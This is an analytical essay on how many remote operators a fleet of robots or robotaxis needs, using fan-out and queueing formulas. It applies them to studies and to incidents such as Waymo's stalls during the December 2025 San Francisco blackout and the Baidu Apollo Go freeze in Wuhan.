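How often a robot finds its operator busy depends on how many robots share that operator, how often they request help and how long each request takes. Fan-out is the simplest way to calculate how many robots one operator can serve, but it doesn't account for waiting.

### Fan-out

Suppose a robot works acceptably for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's time before it can work for another 59. While it works, the operator can give a minute each to 59 other robots. Counting the first robot too, the operator can serve 60:

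fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60

Olsen and Wood, who studied simulated search robots in *Fan-out*, defined the ratio slightly differently, as activity time (how long a robot makes progress after a command) divided by interaction time. If the robot keeps moving while the operator attends to it, this gives the same result as the formula above. If the robot stands idle during the interaction, the result is one lower. A car needs steering almost the whole time it moves, so a driver's fan-out is one. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

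Both times are hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long each ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. These times were too long because, in actual use, people gave robots short tasks they trusted them to finish and redirected them before they hit an obstacle. Interaction time includes choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving the problem and entering a command. Most of it is thinking, which nobody can time directly. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, so a fan-out calculated from tests with one robot is probably too high.

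Neglect time also rests on the assumption that a robot does worse the longer it is alone, which isn't always true. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered a simulated swarm of 40 robots. When communication was delayed by 10 seconds in each direction, people gave fewer steering commands and the swarm held together better but found fewer targets.

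With 60 robots, the operator in the example has no free time. This works only if the robots' requests are evenly spaced. If they ask at random moments, two requests will arrive in some minutes and none in others, and the operator can't use an empty minute to answer a future request. The queue would grow until enough robots were waiting to noticeably reduce the number of new requests.

### Adding the wait to fan-out

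To correct for this, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

One minute of waiting cuts the number of robots one operator can serve from 60 to 59 ÷ 2 + 1 = 30.5. A one-minute wait is about right for that many robots, because if 30 robots each request help once an hour at random moments, the operator is busy half the time and requests wait a minute on average. But the wait depends on the number of robots, so using the formula requires a rough estimate of the answer first.

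Cummings and Mitchell tested it on 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft sent to destroy air defenses. They did this in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each group of three people used a different display. The most basic display was a table of text, and another showed the same schedule as a timeline. A third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. The most automated display used management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

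Including the waiting times from the busier session lowered the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% even for management by exception, which is highly automated. The display with recommendations worked badly because people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and long queues formed.

Most of the waiting, however, happened because the operator hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds for this reason, and 35 seconds in a queue while the operator was busy with another aircraft. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. These percentages may not apply to other systems, because the study had only three people per display and its simulation ran several times faster than real time. But the cause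 matters for staffing, because a robot that can recognize that it needs help and send an alert doesn't depend on an operator noticing the problem.

The formula treats waiting only as lost working time. If a delivery robot parked in an empty lot and a humanoid about to fall have the same neglect, interaction and waiting times, they get the same fan-out, even though the delivery robot would lose only working time during the wait and the humanoid might fall on someone.

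The average wait also doesn't show how many requests wait much longer. In the example with 30 robots and an average wait of one minute, about 30% of requests wait longer than a minute and 4% wait longer than five. A center that staffs to meet a deadline has to know how many requests will miss it.

### A queue with several operators

The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish telephone engineer, gives that number for a center where several operators share one queue. Let *a* be the average number of operators busy at once, which is requests per minute times minutes per request. Let *c* be the number of operators on duty, which must be more than *a*, and *s* the average handling time. Then

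*X* = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

chance that all operators are busy = *X* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹ ÷ (*c* − 1)! + *X*)

chance of waiting longer than *t* = chance that all are busy × e^(−(*c* − *a*) × *t* ÷ *s*)

The last line means that long waits quickly become rare as the center adds operators beyond *a*. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and don't cause one another, that most are short and a few are long, that any operator can take any request, and that operators answer in order of arrival.

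If 240 robots each ask for help once an hour and requests last one minute on average, the center receives four requests a minute and *a* is 4. The center accepts that 1 request in 1,000 may wait longer than its allowance, which is the time left for the queue after the other parts of the response time. That would be about one late request every four hours.

| Allowed queue wait | Operators needed | Robots per operator | Late requests per 1,000 | Late per 1,000 with one operator fewer |
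|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 40 | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 1 minute | 9 | 27 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| 10 seconds | 11 | 22 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| None | 12 | 20 | 0.96 | 3.0 |

The last column shows that none of these rows could meet the one-minute target with fewer operators, though eight operators would only just miss it. With nine operators, for example, all are busy 2.4% of the time, and 0.7% of the requests that arrive during that time wait longer than a minute. Multiplying the two gives 0.16 per 1,000 requests.

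A center also has to avoid overloading its operators. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. Capping utilization at 70% requires 4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7 operators, which rounds up to six.

For robots that can wait five minutes, the workload cap and the queue calculation both give six operators. If the robots could wait seven minutes, five operators would answer nearly all of them in time but would be busy 80% of the time, so the cap would still require six. Workload therefore determines how many operators are needed when robots can wait that long. When robots can wait a minute or less, the number depends on the deadline instead, and the operators are busy at most 44% of the time.

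The limit that matters depends on the size of the fleet, so the next table repeats the calculation for fleets a tenth as large and ten times as large.

| | 24 robots | 240 robots | 2,400 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators for a 5-minute allowance | 2 | 6 | 42 |
| Operators for a 1-minute allowance | 3 | 9 | 46 |
| Operators for a 10-second allowance | 4 | 11 | 56 |
| Operators for no allowance | 4 | 12 | 62 |
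| Operators for the 70% cap | 1 | 6 | 58 |

A center needs the larger of two numbers of operators, the one for its allowance and the one for the cap. With 24 robots, the allowance sets the number in every row. One operator would be busy only 40% of the time, but about 2% of requests would wait longer than five minutes. With 2,400 robots, the cap requires 58 operators, which is enough for every allowance in the table unless the robots can't wait at all, in which case the center needs 62.

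So robots that can't wait for help increase staffing needs mainly at small centers. A large center needs few extra operators to keep waits short, but only if every operator can help any robot. If the robots can't wait and a company splits the 240 among ten cities with separate staff, it needs 40 operators instead of 12.

### When operators cannot share

The tables stop at an allowance of zero, but some robots, like the one rolling toward the junction, need an answer sooner than even an idle operator can give it. Suppose an operator spends a minute on each request, with the first 20 seconds going to orientation, the next 10 to deciding and sending an answer, and the rest to watching the robot carry it out. If we ignore alerting and the robot's own delay, a robot with a 30-second deadline has no time to wait in a queue, and an operator can still serve 20 such robots.

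If the deadline is 25 seconds, the answer comes 5 seconds late even when every operator is free. If it is 15 seconds, it passes before the operator has understood the scene. Someone already watching the robot could skip orientation and answer in 10 seconds, but the 240 robots would then need about 240 people on duty. Shortening the deadline from five and a half minutes to 30 seconds halves the ratio to 20 robots per operator, and shortening it to 25 seconds reduces the ratio to one.

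One person might manage to watch two robots closely in a simple setting, but the ferry experiment in Norway suggests this gets harder as the number of robots grows.

Orientation time therefore determines whether sharing is possible, though it is hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell recorded when people clicked on an aircraft, but couldn't tell from the clicks when those people had understood its situation. They left open how much time people lose when switching between aircraft.

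### The case for counting requests

The number of robots affects the queue formula only through the number of requests they make. A fleet of 480 robots that each ask for help every two hours needs the same number of operators as 240 that each ask every hour. Saephan and Sadler report in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* that a NASA working group on operations with multiple vehicles made a similar suggestion, that an operator's workload depends on the number of exceptions that need a person, not the number of aircraft.

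The calculation supports the group. If each of the 240 robots asked for help half as often, the center would need 4, 6, 8 or 9 operators, depending on the allowance, instead of 6, 9, 11 or 12. Better software could lower the request rate much further. Request rates may differ a hundredfold between kinds of robot, whereas going from one end of the table's range of allowances to the other only doubles the staff. A manager who knows neither the request rate nor the deadlines should probably measure the request rate first, if the robots can wait at least as long as an idle operator takes to answer.

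But Saephan and Sadler's results show that waits can be long even when the workload is reasonable. They modeled one remote pilot making radio calls to air traffic controllers for 4 to 12 air taxis around San Francisco Bay. They took the length of a call, about 14 seconds, from an earlier experiment with 12 licensed pilots, and simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft.

| Aircraft | Pilot's utilization | Average queue wait (seconds) |
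|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 |
| 6 | 42% | 10 |
| 8 | 55% | 17 |
| 10 | 68% | 30 |
| 12 | 80% | 56 |

Tripling the number of aircraft made the wait almost ten times as long. Saephan and Sadler cite research that puts the best operator utilization between 40% and 70%, which would make six to ten aircraft a suitable load for one operator. With ten aircraft, the average wait is 30 seconds. An air taxi flying at 100 knots covers about 0.8 nautical miles in that time, so a pilot who needs permission to enter controlled airspace would have to plan the call well ahead or have the aircraft circle.

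Even these waits are a best case, because the model assumes the pilot can switch between aircraft instantly. Utilization also doesn't show whether calls are bunched together. Among the runs Saephan and Sadler plotted, those with the lowest utilization for a given number of aircraft tended to have longer peak queues than typical runs, because the calls came close together with idle stretches in between.

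When robots can't wait long for help, it is hard to keep operators busy within the 40% to 70% range. The 12 operators who serve 240 robots with no allowance are busy only a third of the time. The center needs that idle time to answer quickly, but it may make the operators less alert. The center could give them other work, as long as they can drop it immediately.

### Serving the nearest deadline first

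A center can also reduce late answers without hiring anyone by changing the order in which operators take requests. Suppose an operator becomes free while three robots are waiting, and each needs a minute of help. A robot on a wide sidewalk asked first and can wait another 20 minutes. A parked robotaxi asked next and can wait five. A robot blocking a lane asked last and can wait 90 seconds. If the operator helps them in order of arrival, the robot in the lane waits two minutes and is answered 30 seconds late. If the operator helps the robot with the nearest deadline first, none of them is answered late.

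When one operator has several requests waiting and all take equally long, this rule meets every deadline if any order can. It can do harm when the center is overloaded. Suppose each request takes a minute, one robot's deadline passed ten seconds ago, and two others can wait 30 and 90 seconds. Taking the late robot first makes both of the others 30 seconds late. Taking it last keeps them on time but leaves it waiting another two minutes. The better choice depends on whether the late robot is in growing danger or only losing time.

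Giving urgent requests priority helps most when some robots can wait and others can't. Suppose 24 of the 240 robots can't wait at all and the other 216 can wait five minutes. If operators answer requests in order of arrival, the center needs 12 operators to protect the 24 from delays. With six operators and urgent requests moved to the front of the queue, 28% of urgent requests would still arrive when every operator is busy, and those would wait roughly ten seconds. If operators can also interrupt a less urgent request when an urgent one arrives, six are enough for the whole fleet.

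An operator who interrupts work on one robot to help another has to understand the first robot's situation again when they return. A remote driver can't stop controlling a vehicle at all while it is moving.

Software might help decide which cars the operator should attend to first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that reads what each car has detected and how it plans to move, then writes a short explanation for the operator and rates how urgently the car needs attention. A rating of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate safety problem. The messages are about 40 kilobytes each, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera images, so the system could check even cars that haven't asked for help.

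The ratings would put a dangerous plan ahead of a merely slow one, but they don't include deadlines. A center would also need to know whether a safely stopped car will stay safe for a minute or an hour. The model takes an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, which is too slow for some emergencies. Peng and colleagues want the explanations to help operators who switch between cars, but they report improvements in text quality and rating accuracy, which don't show how much time an operator would save.

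### Studies of remote vehicle centers

Hampshire and colleagues' proposal to ask several people for help in advance creates a staffing problem, because each car's request becomes several tasks that arrive together. They analyzed this problem in a 2020 companion paper, with Andrew Daw as first author. They assumed that tasks take one minute on average and aimed for no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that the center is at full capacity. They estimated how often cars would ask for help from 2018 reports of how often test cars in California needed a person to take over.

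By one calculation, a center handling all the peak-hour traffic in New York would need 27.1 operators for each task in a batch. If every request created 100 tasks, the center would need 2,710 operators.

This figure looks too low. Hampshire and colleagues report that operators are busy 87.3% of the time, so about 23.7 of the 27.1 would be busy on average. By their own approximation, the number needed varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so it would exceed 27.1 about one time in six, not one in 1,000. The same approximation gives about 34 operators per task for New York, or 3,400 people with 100 tasks per request. They offer it only as a guide to intuition, but rounding probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

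Two of their conclusions do not depend on those figures. The first is that the staff needed grows more slowly than the number of requests. Minneapolis has 48% as much driving as Los Angeles but, by the approximation, needs 55% as many staff. The second is that doubling the size of each batch doubles the staff needed, so a center that treated 100 simultaneous tasks as 100 unrelated requests would hire too few people. Asking many people at once might get a car an answer before a short deadline, but the center would have to keep all of them available.

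In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated a day of freight traffic in the Dutch province of South Holland. Remote drivers handled about 1,240 truck tours, 1% of the total, and controlled the truck for the whole of each trip. A driver could switch to another truck only while the first was being loaded or unloaded, or after it had finished its tour.

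With six remote drivers for every ten trucks, there was almost no delay. With five, trucks waited about 4 to 10 minutes on average. With three drivers for every ten trucks on a nine-hour shift, waits in the queue averaged 85 minutes, and finishing all the deliveries took 86% longer than normal. The remote drivers in that scenario were busy 72% of the time on average over the whole simulation, just above the 70% cap. This average was a poor guide to waiting times because many trucks were ready to leave at about the same time in the morning.

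When the center operated for 24 hours from midnight, average waits were only 4 to 12 minutes with 250 drivers for 800 trucks, almost the same ratio that had failed on the other schedule. The waits were shorter because trips were more spread out over the day.

These trucks waited while parked before a trip. An 85-minute wait would block a loading dock and delay deliveries, but it probably wouldn't endanger anyone. The simulation doesn't include trucks that need help after stopping in traffic. Madadi and colleagues also assumed that a remote driver needs zero to three minutes to take over a truck, which is reasonable at a loading dock but could be far too long on a highway.

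### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. That ratio doesn't show whether the agents were overworked or mostly idle, because the company would not tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often its cars request help.

Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per agent is consistent with very different request rates. If 70 agents work at the 70% cap, 49 are busy on average. With one-minute requests, they could handle about 490,000 a week. Waymo's cars were giving just over 400,000 rides a week, so that would be more than one request per ride. If the cars made a tenth as many requests, only about five agents would be busy on average, and a car would almost never wait for one.

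Some of the 70 agents also belong to an event response team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so they may not all be available for routine requests. The ratio also doesn't account for what the cars do while they wait. If most of them are safely parked or solve the problem themselves, an agent could perhaps serve more than 43. But when a car is in front of an ambulance, 43 cars per agent could be too many even if the average wait is a few seconds.

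The figure is also getting old. Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 but does not disclose its exact fleet sizes, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). That month its cars gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is nearly as many as the whole fleet gave in February, and the number of agents has probably changed too.

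## When waiting robots block each other and create more requests

The Erlang C formula assumes that one robot's wait never causes another robot's request. That is reasonable for laboratory arms at separate benches but not for cars on a street, where a car that stops in its lane to wait for an answer can block the car behind it, which may then request help too.

Suppose a robotaxi stops at a junction and sends a request for permission to cross. While it waits, a second robotaxi comes up behind it, can't find a way around and sends its own request. A bus driver stuck behind them both tells the transit control room, a resident phones the city, and a 911 dispatcher phones the company because an ambulance needs the street. People now have five requests and calls to handle instead of one. If a remote answer doesn't get the first car moving, someone has to drive out through the traffic it helped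 cause and move it.

Requests can also bunch together because they share a cause, such as a power cut that knocks out a hundred traffic lights. This also breaks the formula's assumption, but it adds a limited amount of work, and the queue shrinks as operators catch up. When waiting robots block each other, they create more requests for as long as they wait, so the queue can keep growing after the original cause has passed.

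### When the queue stops recovering

The 240 robots in the earlier example make four requests a minute between them, and each request takes an operator one minute. Now suppose that every minute a robot waits creates 0.1 further requests, so that ten robots waiting for a minute create one. The new requests also wait and create more. If the average wait is *W* minutes, then

requests per minute = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.1 × *W*)

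A one-minute wait raises the load from 4 requests a minute to 4.4, a three-minute wait raises it to 5.7, and a five-minute wait doubles it to 8. As the wait approaches ten minutes, the load grows without limit, because at ten minutes each request creates another one.

Six operators can answer six requests a minute. When 20 robots are waiting, they create two requests a minute on top of the usual four, so the operators only just keep up. The queue tends to shrink when fewer than 20 robots are waiting, but with more than 20 it tends to grow even if nothing else goes wrong.

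| Operators | Robots waiting when the queue stops recovering | Wait at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 3 min 20 s |
| 9 | 50 | 5 min 33 s |
| 12 | 80 | 6 min 40 s |

After a power cut adds 30 requests at once, six operators would clear them in 15 minutes if waiting robots didn't block others and create more requests. When they do, six operators never clear the backlog, which grows to about 47 waiting robots after ten minutes and 94 after twenty. Nine operators would clear the same 30 requests in about nine minutes.

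Help also has to come early. Three more operators could shrink the queue if they joined the first six within about 11 minutes. Taking the other robots out of service, which stops all the ordinary requests, would work if done within about 14 minutes. After that, the waiting robots alone create more requests than six operators can answer.

By the earlier calculation, six operators were enough for robots that can wait five minutes. But with this much feedback, about once every day or two, enough ordinary requests would bunch together by chance to create a queue that six operators could not clear, even without a power cut. With nine operators, this would almost never happen by chance.

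The figure of 0.1 is invented, and robotaxi companies do not appear to have published a real one. The real figure would be close to zero for a robot on a wide sidewalk and could be much higher for one at a busy junction. The growth slows when few moving robots are left to block, although people can keep phoning.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for the answer. According to Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

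The sequence below combines Waymo's (2026) answers to questions from California's Public Utilities Commission, the city's reply in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which draws on text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
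| About 3:00 | 911 dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
| 4:00 | Waymo tells a newspaper that its cars are still serving the city |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote agents rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then blocks |
| 5:28 | City staff ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew in Chinatown, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
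| 5:46 | Lurie texts Mawakana about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends service; city staff call again to ask when a crew will reach the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 | Mawakana texts that all cars have pulled over or are heading back to base |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo's filing puts the start of notable trouble at about 5 p.m., but the substation incident came more than two and a half hours earlier. The first resident's complaint about a stalled car came at about 2:30, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

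Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both gave the number of stops, more than 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 city hall hearing lists at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two, but the city's records include at least four moved by first responders. A California State Assembly background paper says Waymo's vehicles finished their trips and returned to the depot, which can't be true of every car.

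The stop count is an imperfect measure of the disruption. According to Waymo, it includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objected that it leaves out shorter stalls that can also back up traffic. Waymo also gave no figure for a normal Saturday. In its own records, the city found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes the true number of incidents was much higher, because its staff put their core duties ahead of paperwork.

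Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, or about five minutes each. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call, on a day when the city's 911 center received 43% more calls than average. Earlier, on June 8, 2025, five calls to the hotline lasting 38 minutes brought no effective response, according to SFMTA.

### How much of the loop is documented

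City records show that stopped cars led to calls from residents, transit operators and dispatchers, which went into a second queue, on the hotline. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to first responders, so a shortage in one queue apparently spread to the other. Stops also create work for a third team, Waymo's rider support, which contacts passengers when the car detects that a trip has been interrupted.

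The evidence that Waymo cars caused requests from other Waymo cars is weaker. A quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved several driverless cars. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. The Taxi Workers Alliance filed a photograph of at least ten in a line near Broadway and Powell Street, and pointed out that a stop sign controls that stretch, so a dark signal can't explain the line. In its filing, Waymo lists yielding behind another stationary vehicle as one possible cause of stops.

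None of this shows that the cars at the back of a line asked for help, or that such requests made up much of the backlog. Some of the cars may have been stuck in traffic caused by human drivers.

The timing is also ambiguous. Reports peaked after Waymo suspended service, as one would expect if waiting cars were still creating new problems. But after the suspension, cars still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark signals on the way home. A widely shared video showed a jam outside Waymo's depot at 14th and Folsom streets. Waymo had begun recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its facilities were losing power.

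Data that Waymo has not released could settle much of this. In January the company refused to give state regulators the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. According to the Taxi Workers Alliance, it still had not disclosed the number of requests, the response times, how many cars stalled at intersections, or the average and longest stops. At the March hearing Waymo declined to say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic. With the time and place of each request, an analyst could check whether requests rose faster than the number of cars reaching dark traffic signals.

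### Three explanations for the delays

Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog. Koopman, the safety researcher, partly agreed. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once.

The backlog is hard to explain from the published numbers. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over four hours, there were 29 a minute. Even if each had taken a minute of an agent's time, they would have occupied about 29 agents, and Waymo had around 70 on duty worldwide two months later. Had the same crossings come within an hour and a half, they would have needed 78 agents at a minute each. Waymo describes the requests as only occasional, so something else must have added to the strain, such as many requests arriving at once, long handling times, too few free agents or waiting cars causing further requests.

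Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" worse than those from the staff shortage alone. When robotaxis block each other in a line, answering the fourth car achieves nothing until the first three have moved, so the center needs to know which car is blocking which to answer them in the right order.

A second explanation is that the power cut disrupted mobile networks, so cars couldn't reach the agents. Self-driving experts suspected this at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson blamed some delays on the scale of the outage and its effect on "local connectivity," Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell reported. But in its blog post the next day and its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume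 of requests and didn't mention connectivity. Neither news report includes measurements from phone companies. Poor connections may have made the backlog worse, since an agent takes longer to understand a scene when the video is slow, but there is little evidence that they were the main cause.

The third explanation, that Waymo suspended service too late, has better support. Dispatchers had been calling for almost three hours before the suspension, and Koopman said the company should have stopped as soon as its cars started having problems. Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that the company didn't pause immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo also said PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. That excuse has some basis, because a later hearing found that PG&E's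 software had produced inaccurate estimates, Local News Matters reported.

The late suspension helps explain the backlog, because so many cars were still on the streets to join the queue. A suspension at 4 p.m. would have given Waymo an hour to park cars before requests surged. In the invented example the company had 14 minutes to act, while Waymo acted about 55 minutes after the surge began. Waymo has since added internal alerts for sudden rises in dark-signal requests and made software changes that should reduce those requests.

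### A fleet that stopped at the same moment

On March 31, 2026, over a hundred robotaxis run by Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service froze at the same time in Wuhan (Gioino, 2026). Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The doors did open, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reported. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stalled cars, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

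Police in Wuhan suspected a system failure. If that is right, the stoppage had a common cause and could spread without cars blocking each other. The queue in Wuhan started close to its full length, whereas in San Francisco cars stopped one after another over several hours, and most drove on by themselves once they could. More remote operators would probably have made little difference in Wuhan if the cars couldn't act on instructions.

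Police received reports "one after another," according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) reported that company staff went out to the cars with traffic officials. In a stoppage like this, the wait may depend on how many people can travel to the cars. If 20 crews each took 15 minutes to reach and move a car, they would need 75 minutes to clear a hundred cars. Stalled cars on elevated roads could also slow the crews down, making the remaining cars wait longer.

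A long wait can also turn a car that only needs advice or a clear road into one that needs a crew. After San Francisco's fireworks on July 4, 2026, heavy traffic and unplanned road closures trapped at least a dozen Waymo cars, according to ALT 98.7 FM's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). Some ran out of battery in the jam and then needed tow trucks, which had to reach them through streets the stalled cars were helping to block.

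## Changing what the robot does instead of adding operators

More remote operators could not have recharged the robotaxis that ran out of battery in San Francisco on July 4. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the stranded cars blocked traffic for hours. If they had parked away from the crowds while they still had charge, the same wait would have harmed almost nobody. Several changes like this can give a robot more time to wait for help, but they lead to extra requests, slower trips or fewer robots at work.

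### Asking earlier

A robot that asks for help only after it has stopped spends the whole response time standing still. In an example from *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), an automated car detects a smoking manhole cover as an obstacle and stops in front of it after 6 seconds. A remote operator tells the car it can drive through, and the car returns to fully automated mode at 78 seconds. Asking at the start would have saved at most 6 seconds. The car would need information from beyond the range of its sensors to ask a minute ahead, such as a map of roadworks or a report from another car.

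Early requests also create more work, because some are for problems the robot would have solved on arrival. If half are, the 240 robots in the earlier example make eight requests a minute instead of four, and the 70% utilization cap by itself requires 12 operators instead of six. Letting robots cancel requests they no longer need avoids some of this work.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a similar choice for software agents that share one person, such as programs that each prepare a purchase for the same manager. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Having other work can make it better to ask early, because the agent can do that work while it waits. In one worked case, letting the agent withdraw its question lowers the model's total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but raises the chance that the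 manager has to answer, from 50% to 75%. So a robot that asks early and keeps working may finish sooner but take up more of its operator's time.

Wang and colleagues also proved that no method of scoring each task separately always picks the right question to answer first. In their example, the manager should answer the urgent one of two waiting questions. But if a third arrives that only the manager can settle, the urgent one should wait, because the agent that asked it will probably find its own answer. Their model counts delays and fees, so it doesn't cover a robot that becomes dangerous at a certain moment.

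A robot can also learn which requests are worth making. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated exploration runs to train software that decides when to ask by predicting whether the robot will make progress alone and whether a person's help would be useful. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors in 10-minute sessions while also checking its photographs of objects. They received an average of 17.0 alerts per session under a simple rule that sent an alert when the robot stood still or explored nothing new for 10 to 12 seconds. With the trained software, they received 10.7 alerts and rated their workload lower, and the robot explored 678 square meters instead of 596.

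Each of these robots had its own supervisor. Jiang and colleagues left the case of several robots competing for one operator to future work, so their policy doesn't account for a queue. They also trained the policy to explore more ground, not to avoid danger.

### Choosing where to wait

A delivery robot that needs approval to use a railway crossing can request it from the sidewalk and enter only once it has approval and the far side is clear. This makes the trip slower, and the robot may have to take a detour if no answer comes. Waiting on the sidewalk also doesn't help a robot that breaks down between the rails. If a robot takes 7 seconds to cross and breaks down once in every 1,000 hours of driving, it will break down on about one crossing in 500,000. A fleet that makes 4,000 crossings a day would then have a robot stranded on the tracks about every four months.

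*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for roads. In its example, a car reaches a construction site that its software can't handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and its software wasn't designed to drive there. Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow remote operation only where the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a separate system built for that purpose.

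Braking in a straight line would not be enough, because it doesn't account for the surroundings. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that it could be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle following. Unless a company pays for a better system, the rule would prohibit remote help in some of the places where cars need it most.

Moving to a better stopping place can make the operator's job safer as well as less urgent. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites research suggesting that a remote driver can safely take over only if the car is moving at less than 10 mph or has already pulled onto the shoulder. However, moving can injure people if the car's software wrongly determines that it is safe, as happened when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

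A humanoid carrying a box can put it down and sit before asking for help, or while it waits. If this takes 25 seconds and getting back to work takes another 25, the robot loses about 33 minutes in a shift with 40 requests. That is wasteful if operators usually answer within 20 seconds. The robot could put the box down every time but sit only if the center expects a wait of more than a minute. If the request is about a failing motor, it should sit right away, before the motor stops working.

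### Using people on site and limiting the fleet

In a warehouse, a trained worker can move a stopped robot without waiting for a remote operator, which is cheap if the worker is already there. On city streets, the company has to pay people to be nearby or depend on police officers and firefighters. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials and Waymo agree that driverless cars rely too much on first responders to remove them when they break down. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that first responders also said they struggled to move the cars during the blackout.

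*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes a control center with a field operator who checks each vehicle on site and switches on its sensors before it starts work. A field operator could also move stalled vehicles, but this would shorten the wait only for vehicles nearby.

When waits start to grow, a company can also take robots out of service, much as air traffic managers hold flights on the ground. In the earlier example with 240 robots and six operators, the queue stopped recovering once 20 robots were waiting. With 120 robots in service, that wouldn't happen until 40 were waiting.

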